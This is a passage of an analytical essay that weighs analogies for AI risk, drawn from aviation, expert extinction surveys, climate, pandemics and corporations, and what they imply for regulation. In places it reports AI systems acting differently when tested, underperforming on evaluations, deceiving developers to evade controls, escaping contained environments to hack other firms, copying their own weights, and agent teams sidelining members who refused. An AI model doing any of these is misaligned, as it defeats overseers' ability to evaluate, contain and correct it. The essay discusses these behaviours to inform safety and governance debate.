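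Smaller failures also have to share their causes with the worst ones. A small crack in a fuselage grows into a large one, and it looks the same whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI system that recognizes a test might behave well until the test is over. Developers who corrected only the misbehaviour they saw could leave the rest in place, or even teach the system to hide it better. But testers would probably catch a system that hides things badly, and developers could learn a lot from it. The history of jets can't show whether testers will catch such systems while the systems are still weak.

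LeCun has also compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today with worrying about jet engine safety in 1920, in a remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He is right that engineers can't work out the details of a machine nobody has designed. But the first jet airliner, the Comet, didn't enter passenger service until 1952, 32 years later, while Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years. Five to ten years before the Comet entered service was 1942 to 1947, when engineers were already building jet engines and had good reason to worry about their safety.

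His own plan is to hard-wire guardrails so that a system cannot produce output that violates them. If that works, AI would be safe by design, and the slow improvement of airliners would add little to the argument.

Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that safety will take care of itself, since people will pay for it as they give AI more important work. But it warns that markets and institutions may adapt too slowly. Airlines had an unusually strong reason to want safe planes, because most people who died in crashes were their own customers. A careless AI developer, by contrast, could harm millions of people who never used its products.

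### Whether to board

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, ask readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it told them it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They say that half of the more than 700 researchers surveyed in 2022 put the chance of human extinction from AI, or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, at 10% or more. When Raskin repeated the comparison in a television interview, the host answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to the forum post *Video Link*.

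The figures come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In the main question about risk, AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, though 48% of respondents gave it at least 10% and 25% gave it zero.

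Random subsets of the respondents answered more specific questions. One was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was about the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome.

| Year | Outcome asked about | Number who answered | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
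| 2022 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Put to all respondents | 5% |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 149 | 5% |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% |

The essay's wording best fits the question about control, which 162 people answered, not 700. The 48% came from the larger group, who were judging "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction only as an example. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the extinction questions. Some critics wrongly assumed that most respondents had skipped them.

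The respondents also weren't the engineers who built the plane, since many people who publish machine learning papers had no part in building the leading companies' models. Some people at those companies have given similar numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But both work on AI safety, and people who choose that work are probably more worried than their colleagues.

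The newest edition of the survey with published results is from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The mean answer to the plain extinction question was 16.2%, far above the median, because some people gave very high numbers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon".

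The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question before the event began. AI Impacts tried to avoid this kind of self-selection by not mentioning risk in its invitations. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so worried enthusiasts can't account for that figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some sceptics, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, did not take part, but AI Impacts thinks there were few of them.

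In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that most are not concerned. Only 4% of those invited took part. Its questions were about attitudes and worries rather than probabilities, so someone whose greatest worry is misinformation might still give extinction a 5% chance.

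More seriously, nobody has measured these probabilities. In 2022 the median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction through AI of any kind, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that this happened by chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that respondents found a specific story more believable than a bare outcome. Many experts also haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

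Giansiracusa (2023) called the essay's comparison "wildly misleading", because flight safety rests on data and well-understood physics while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made a similar complaint about Hubinger's figure. With seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, the chance of one on a given flight is about 1 in 5.8 million. A 10% chance is 580,000 times as high and would mean about 11,000 crashes a day at today's traffic. An engineer who gave a plane a 10% chance of crashing would presumably have found something badly wrong with it, whereas an AI researcher who says 10% is expressing uncertainty about something that has never happened.

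AI Impacts replies that even rough guesses refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, and that policymakers have to guess about the future whatever they decide. This is a good defence of asking researchers. A passenger would also be wise not to board if the engineers had only a strong hunch that the plane might crash. Few people would board even at a 1% risk, so it matters little whether the right figure is 5% or 10%. But before anyone scrapped the plane, the passenger would want to know what the hunch was based on.

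Someone who refuses to board a plane is safe if it crashes, but nobody can opt out of a disaster that kills everyone. Harari and colleagues recognize this when they describe companies racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". This lack of choice makes the risk harder to justify, because most people never agreed to it, but it also means that one person or company achieves little by refusing to take part.

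Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

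The boarding question also leaves out the harm that can come from not flying. Someone who skips a flight usually loses a day or so, but a patient with a failing heart may accept an operation with a 10% chance of death because doing nothing is more dangerous. If AI could cure major diseases or prevent other catastrophes, the decision might be more like the patient's. Harari and colleagues accept that AI could help defeat cancer, but answer that the height of a skyscraper doesn't matter if its foundation collapses. This answer assumes the risk is large enough to outweigh the benefits, which their opponents dispute.

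They want AI companies to slow down, though, not stop forever, so the choice is between boarding now and boarding after more inspection. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 5%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if AI could have prevented more than two thirds of all deaths during those ten years. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. But the calculation assumes that people would use the time to make AI safer, and we can't learn from the aircraft analogy how much ten years would help.

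### Regulating AI like aviation

Hatz lists aviation, nuclear power, and the internet among the technologies that AI governance scholars often compare with AI. They could borrow parts of aviation regulation such as certification before use, independent investigation of accidents, and protection for people who report near misses.

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration has to certify its design. The usual standard is that a failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show that a design meets this standard, because a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% confident (−ln 0.05 / 10⁻⁹), which would take one plane some 340,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from what they know about the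 parts. If each of three hydraulic systems has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

The calculation depends on a specification of what the plane must do, known operating conditions such as speed, altitude and weight, and an understanding of why parts fail. Even then, engineers sometimes get the causes of failure wrong. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The crash killed 112 people.

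General-purpose AI models lack most of what aircraft certification requires. Developers can't specify the right response to every request, because people use the same model for homework, medical questions and programming, and some users deliberately try to make it misbehave. Nobody can use the failure rates of a model's parts to calculate how often the whole model will fail, which would also be a problem for anyone who copied the rules for nuclear plants. A developer can add a second model to monitor the first, much as aircraft designers add a spare hydraulic system, but two models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

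Certification would work better for a narrow product, such as a system that reads one kind of X-ray. A regulator could still block the release of any general-purpose model that failed particular tests, such as a test of whether it refuses to help build a biological weapon. But passing would give much weaker assurance than an aircraft certificate does.

Regulators also need expertise of their own. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The plane's flight control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and this contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would probably rely on companies even more, because so many of the people who understand the newest models work for them.

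Aviation's investigation and reporting practices are easier for AI safety to borrow, since they don't require anyone to know in advance how a system will fail. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the FAA, whose own mistakes may have contributed to them. Near misses can be as informative as crashes. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from across American aviation and removed the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

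California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply part of this approach to AI. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. It also includes one important kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. But a break-in by a model to another company's computers during a test, which happened several times in 2026, might not count if nobody was injured.

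Companies can be fined under both laws for failing to report, but neither law offers anything like the FAA's leniency towards people who admit mistakes. California's whistleblower protections mainly help employees who want to expose their employer's conduct. Neither law sets up an independent board whose sole job is to find out why an incident happened and tell the rest of the industry. Such a board might be quite useful, since developers use similar training methods and could learn from one another's failures, as airlines that fly the same planes do. Companies would probably resist, because a full explanation could reveal how they train their models.

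In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic used a banking analogy instead. It announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Continuous supervision suits AI better than a single inspection, because developers keep changing their models. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and it redacted METR's October assessment heavily. Legal authority also works only if examiners use it. The Federal Reserve's examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

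## Climate change and pandemics

No government can deal alone with a danger that crosses borders, so people who want countries to act together on AI often compare it to climate change or pandemics. In October 2023, for example, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI", according to DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023).

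In full, the climate argument has five steps:

1. Companies and countries profit from fossil fuels, while most of the harm falls on other people.
2. Each of them would prefer the others to cut back.
3. Scientists warned of the danger decades ago, but governments delayed, partly because the industry resisted, and the damage grew.
4. AI developers and their governments have similar incentives, and experts are warning again.
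5. Governments should therefore agree on limits for AI now, before the harm is obvious.

By February 2025, Hassabis was using the same history to explain why governments might fail to agree. "Just look at climate," he told Axios (2025). "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." His two views are consistent, because a delay can be both harmful and likely. But how harmful a delay would be depends on how AI would cause harm, while its likelihood depends on who has to agree.

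### Who gains and who pays

The comparison holds well for incentives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical market failure, in which some of the harm from developers' products falls on the rest of society. If someone uses an AI system to make fake sexual images of a real person, the harm falls on that person and usually not on the developer. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, so companies are tempted to put speed ahead of safety, as are governments that see AI as strategically important. A system built in one country can also do harm in another.

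Restraint by one party may achieve less in AI than in climate policy. Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so a country responsible for 1% of that adds just under 0.002 °C in a decade. Halving its emissions would prevent half of that warming whatever other countries do, provided its factories don't move abroad.

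Now suppose that one careless AI developer has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that four careful ones have a 0.5% chance each. If these invented risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.8%. It falls only to 9.4% if one of the careful developers stops, but to 2% if the careless one does. The careful developers are probably the most willing to stop, so voluntary restraint may reduce the risk only a little, and an agreement that leaves out the most reckless developer may not reduce it much more.

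On the other hand, an agreement on AI would need far fewer parties than one on climate change. Nearly everyone causes some carbon emissions, but few organizations can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading AI model. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which the United States and China produced almost 89% of the notable AI models of 2024. The two countries emit less than half of the world's carbon dioxide. Rules that only these two governments enforced could cover most leading developers, at least until cheaper training lets many others catch up.

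Ozone depletion may be a better environmental analogy in this respect. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit those gases in 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Speakers can therefore present environmental cooperation as a failure or a success, depending on whether they choose climate change or ozone. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes that worked in refrigerators. A similar agreement might work for AI if narrower systems could provide most of what people want from superintelligence, but nobody knows whether they could.

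Industry resistance also differs. Oil companies spent years publicly casting doubt on global warming, although Exxon's own scientists had predicted it quite accurately. AI companies say openly that their products could cause a catastrophe, but also that competition prevents them from slowing down. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) answered that the race is "the product of choices" and that the companies could slow down, though it advised governments not to count on them doing so.

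An oil company's admission that its product was dangerous would have been easy to believe because it went against the company's interest. But an AI company's warning can also advertise how powerful its product is. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents.

### Measuring the danger

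Climate scientists can say how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes because they have a measured quantity and a physical model tested against decades of observations. They still disagree about details, such as how clouds will respond, but almost none of them doubts that people are warming the planet.

AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent measure. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much computing power went into training them. But developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Even a perfect count of computing power wouldn't measure how likely a model was to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction from loss of control plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that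 monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Experts also disagree about the remedy. Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that the answer to climate change is to "just stop burning carbon", but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." This weakens the argument for early action more than the lack of a measured quantity does. Almost any cut in emissions helps, and a government that cuts too early loses some money. An early AI rule might cover the wrong systems or make developers spend effort on tests that don't work, and it could be hard to repeal.

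Global warming is mostly gradual, although ice sheets and ocean currents could change abruptly, so governments have had decades of visible damage to respond to. AI might cause harm with much less warning, because new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and some models can detect when they are being tested. If so, governments that wait for clear damage could act too late, but those that act early will have less evidence of harm to show voters when asking them to accept the costs.

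The history of climate policy is therefore good evidence that companies and governments will put off a costly remedy even when they know what it is, but much weaker evidence about what they should do while experts still disagree about the remedy.

### A climate panel for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, has also served as a model for AI governance. Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, it does not carry out inspections. Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that Hassabis thought oversight of AI could start with a similar body. About a week later, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that governments had agreed to an expert report on AI (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He said the way governments set up the IPCC had inspired the idea.

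Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. Its mandate is to give governments a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It does not recommend specific policies. The second and latest edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed. The UN, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and 29 countries each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, declined to back the report.

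The resemblance to the IPCC is looser than Sunak's speech suggests. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. According to SWP (2025), a German institute for international affairs, a core function of the IPCC is to produce a consensus that is "politically legitimized" as well as scientifically sound. The AI report's writers had full discretion over its content, and the governments' nominees only gave feedback. A government can therefore ignore a finding it dislikes in the AI report more easily than one it has approved.

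Government approval is slow, though. Carbon Brief reported in 2026 that countries had failed at five consecutive IPCC meetings to agree on when the next reports should be finished. Such delays matter less for climate science than for AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it more than triples in a year, and would grow about 4,000-fold in the roughly seven years between major IPCC assessments. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were publishing an update before the second edition of their annual report because a year was too long to wait.

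*How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* recounts that governments created the IPCC in 1988, seven years before it concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. A lack of consensus among AI researchers therefore doesn't necessarily make an IPCC for AI premature. But climate scientists could converge because each year added measurements that bore on the same question. AI researchers may not converge in the same way, since each year brings new systems to which the old measurements may no longer apply.

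A report can still be useful when its writers disagree. Contributors to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The second edition divides the dispute over loss of control into three parts: whether AI systems will be able to escape control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them in settings where they could escape. Two experts who give very different odds of catastrophe can then identify which part they disagree about and what evidence might change their minds. They can also agree on facts about existing systems. But no report can reduce their disagreement to a single probability, and a government that wanted one would have to choose which experts to believe.

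In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds that new bodies have begun to summarize evidence but that none forms a scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to try. This seems worth attempting on narrow questions, such as which safety tests work. But a vote on whether AI will cause extinction would only show what researchers believe, as surveys already do.

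In 2025, the UN General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose origins are closer to the IPCC's. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a UN process alongside other efforts, with deep involvement from member states to give its conclusions political legitimacy. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but could lose their chance to act while they wait for it to become conclusive.

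An institution also inherits the reputation of the one it is modeled on. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* calls the climate panel's reports "supposedly authoritative". Readers who share that view will trust an AI panel less because it resembles the IPCC.

### Acting early against exponential growth

Pandemics provide a stronger argument for speed. Each infected person infects several others, so a measure that prevents one early infection also prevents the later ones it would have caused. In early 2020, COVID-19 cases in many countries were doubling about every three days. At that rate, a government that waited two weeks to act faced about 25 times as many cases (2^(14/3) ≈ 25).

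AI ability has also grown exponentially, but much more slowly. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months, which is only about 5% growth in two weeks. A delay of a year or two would matter much more.

Infection counts also track harm more closely than measures of AI capability do. An AI agent that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Infections multiply because they cause further infections, while AI has improved largely because companies keep spending more on chips and research. If they stopped spending, most of the growth would stop. The comparison becomes closer as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, because progress then causes further progress.

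People who cite COVID-19 are also choosing a warning that came true. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond one army base. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials had acted early, which is the lesson people draw from COVID-19, and did some harm for no benefit. A fair argument from pandemics must also count false alarms.

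### Leaks and copies

Dangerous pathogens sometimes escape from laboratories whose staff are trying to contain them. After the 2003 SARS outbreak ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one of them. These cases refute the claim that experts will always contain something they know is dangerous.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These incidents show that AI containment can fail, so the comparison with SARS isn't needed to make that point.

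The comparison matters more for what happens after an escape. A virus can reproduce using the cells of any suitable host, without the host's consent, but a large AI model needs expensive chips that somebody owns and can switch off. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But the models available before December 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Models have improved since then, and one that broke into other people's servers might not need to rent anything. It could also search for ways around defences, whereas a virus gets past them only through random mutation and selection.

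Laboratories work with pathogens at four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous ones. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them. This principle carries over easily to AI, but a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is about to handle, while an AI developer learns what a model can do only after training it. Even then, the developer may underestimate the model if it does worse on tests than it could. Like researchers who study engineered pathogens, developers who test for dangerous abilities may also have to bring out the ability they fear in order to study it.

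### Whether biorisk is a helpful comparison

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (Manheim, 2024) argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could attack computer systems, economies, courts and governments, few of which were designed to withstand it. Doctors and health agencies have well-tested ways to fight epidemics, and laboratory workers have a personal reason to follow safety rules because they could be the first to fall ill. Manheim found little of this in AI and wrote that no organisation existed to receive incident reports. That has partly changed, since California now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

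Some readers thought Manheim overstated how well scientists understand disease. One pointed out that an immunologist can't predict whether a new vaccine will make the immune system attack the body. Manheim answered that immunologists at least know how to find out, through laboratory tests and then trials, while AI developers have no comparable way to verify that a system is safe before they deploy it. This is the most important difference he describes, because it affects any plan to approve AI models the way regulators approve vaccines.

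A commenter named Steve objected to the question itself by asking whether the similarities between him and Manheim were more compelling than the differences. The two men are nearly identical in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels, but they probably have little in common in one about films. Steve concluded that a difference can only count against a particular point the comparison is used to make.

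Steve is right about the logic. AI could attack a wide range of things, and this is a critical disanalogy for someone who expects a single defence, like a vaccine, to work against it, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants to show that careful people can lose control of what they study. Manheim mostly accepts this. He doesn't object to the claim that AI is progressing exponentially and that COVID-19 taught us to intervene early, but he strongly opposes the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

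Manheim and Steve still disagree about how people use the comparison. Manheim thinks many people use it sloppily and would do better to drop it, but he relies on his own experience of these discussions. Steve replies that nobody can explain AI without comparing it to something, and that every comparison misleads if people take it too far.

Crop disease shows that a comparison can be useful even when it is narrow. In the 1840s a blight ruined Ireland's potatoes, in part because most farmers grew the same variety, so their plants had the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that hospitals, banks and schools now rely on products built on a small number of AI models, so one flaw could cause failures in all of them at once. In both cases, the cause is a weakness that every copy shares. But a developer can sometimes repair a model for all its users in a day, whereas the farmers could do nothing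 for the potatoes already in the ground.

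## Corporations

Critics of the technology industry sometimes say that corporations are already powerful artificial agents with bad goals. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, noticed that people who accept this comparison draw opposite conclusions from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are the real threat. Others answer that companies have made people much richer, or that laws keep them under control, and see no reason why superintelligence should turn out worse. Researchers have also used the comparison to argue that economists' work on contracts can help with alignment.

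Companies are an obvious analogy for AI because they can do things that few of their members want. Ajeya Cotra has said that they are made of human parts but often pursue something other than "an uncomplicated average" of those people's goals. Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, quotes this remark in a list of comparisons that he considers mostly shallow, because they seem to supply a model of AI when no such model exists. Her remark doesn't explain why companies behave this way, and arguments from corporations depend on the reason.

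### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

In December 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI in such stories pursues one goal, ignores the harm it does, and never asks whether it should stop.
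2. Technology companies already behave like this, because markets reward growth and don't reward managers for second thoughts.
3. Superintelligence could just as well take some other form, such as a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems.
4. Technologists who expect the strawberry-picker are therefore describing their own companies, and their fear doesn't reflect a real threat from AI.

Later that month, the novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, calling corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Whatever a company makes, it has to bring in revenue or go bankrupt, and he described the 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. Stross dismissed the idea of an approaching singularity and thought Musk didn't see the resemblance between his own companies and the AI Musk feared. But Stross expected new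 uses of AI, such as propaganda aimed at individual voters, to damage society more than companies had.

Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that Chiang had drawn the wrong conclusion from a real similarity. If companies do harm because they optimize for something narrower than what people value, a more capable optimizer might do the same. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't show that fusion power plants are impossible. The reply also disputed Chiang's history, since the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. Even if the billionaires were projecting, their motives would not be evidence of whether they were right.

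Chiang's own example also counts against his first premise. He finds it odd that a brilliant AI could fail to see that covering the planet in strawberries is a bad idea. But he grants that the people who run companies are presumably capable of such insight, and that their companies carry on anyway because the market doesn't reward using it. If so, an AI might also understand the objection and carry on.

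Some readers of the reply thought Chiang was really writing about capitalism and using AI to illustrate it. That reading makes his essay more convincing and is compatible with worrying about AI. Companies build the most capable models, so a company that puts growth ahead of everything else is a source of AI risk.

### What keeps companies in check

The optimistic argument is that corporations already outperform any individual and don't share society's goals, yet governments restrain them by law. Governments could therefore restrain a superintelligence too. To assess this argument, we need to know why the law works on companies.

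Volkswagen is a useful case because its misconduct resembles something people fear from AI. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. In 2014 outside researchers found much higher emissions on the road, but the company stalled regulators for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee told a California official about the software, against his superiors' instructions. American courts later sent an engineer and a manager to prison, and the scandal cost the company more than $30 billion.

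Regulators learned the truth about Volkswagen's emissions cheating partly because an employee refused to go along with the deception. A single AI system isn't made up of people who might refuse. Courts can't imprison it either, although they can punish its developer. The threat of punishment gives the developer a reason to be careful, but it restrains the AI only while the developer controls it.

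A company's staff need clean air, food and a habitable planet like everyone else. This need does little to stop the company from causing harm that is spread widely, because an employee of a polluting factory gets a whole salary while breathing only a small share of the pollution. But it strongly discourages anything that would kill everyone, since nobody in the company could gain. So the fact that no corporation has tried to exterminate humanity is very weak evidence that an AI with no need for humans wouldn't try to.

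To restrain a corporation, a government also has to be powerful enough to enforce the law against it. People who say that governments can restrain corporations usually have in mind companies without armies. By 1803 the British East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. It had controlled Bengal since the middle of the eighteenth century, and the British government didn't take over its Indian territories until 1858.

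Companies are also slow. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work completed in a given time, from latency, the time between a request and the response. A disk full of data sent by post has high throughput but also high latency. Similarly, a large company can do more work in a year than one person could in a lifetime, but it can't react faster than the people who have to read the reports and hold the meetings. This gives governments time to respond, though often not enough. Stross pointed out that Europe's top court did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company was founded. He thought law would work even less well against "true AIs", which would change too fast for it. People who use his description of companies as slow AIs to argue that we can restrain fast ones overlook this difference in speed.

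Adding people also improves the quality of a company's ideas less than one might expect. Miles illustrated this with a simple model in which each person suggests one idea and the team keeps the best. Idea quality is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the average quality of the best idea, both under these assumptions and when the team members think fairly alike.

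| Team size | Best idea, if ideas are independent | Best idea, if ideas have a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |

Miles gave lower averages in his video, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but the returns diminish in the same way. A team of a thousand is much better than one person, but it will never have an idea that none of its members could have. It also has to recognize the best idea. In 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, a commentator thought its move 37 in one game was a mistake. The move probably won the game, and a committee of human players would probably have rejected it.

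Copies of an AI model may think more alike than colleagues do, so the right-hand column may even overstate what the copies can do. But developers can improve every copy's ideas by training a better model, whereas a company can't hire anyone better than the best person alive.

Copying also removes a limit on how fast companies grow. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million copies of its best engineers, each with the original's judgment and unwritten knowledge. It adds that a firm could copy whole teams that had worked well together. A human company would have to find and train new people, and might never reproduce what made the first team good. The number of chips would still limit an automated firm, because each running copy needs computing power, but that limit comes from hardware rather than from how companies work.

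### Teams of AI agents

In 2026, developers often organize AI models into teams with managers, specialists and reviewers, so the comparison with a corporation describes how these teams are structured. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team behaves as well as a single agent running on the same model.

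The study used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten were consulting assignments based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In one, the client wanted to expand a regional bank and raise its profits, as Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst, and emailed one another until one of them wrote the final proposal. On average, the teams' work scored higher for business value and lower for adherence to Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models.

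With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethical adherence, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more assignments, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. If some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the job also tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole job.

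Both patterns also occur in corporate scandals. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out such conflicts, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. An AI model did most of the scoring, but human raters found the same gap when they assessed 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one. The result still refutes the idea that a team of well-behaved agents must behave well.

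Corporations are therefore a better guide to how AI might go wrong when agents work in teams, but not a better guide to how the law could restrain it. An employee whose colleagues bypass him can still call a regulator, as one at Volkswagen did. An AI agent can usually send messages only through the channels its developers give it. But developers can record every message the agents exchange, while employers can't record everything their employees say to each other in person.

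### Incomplete contracts

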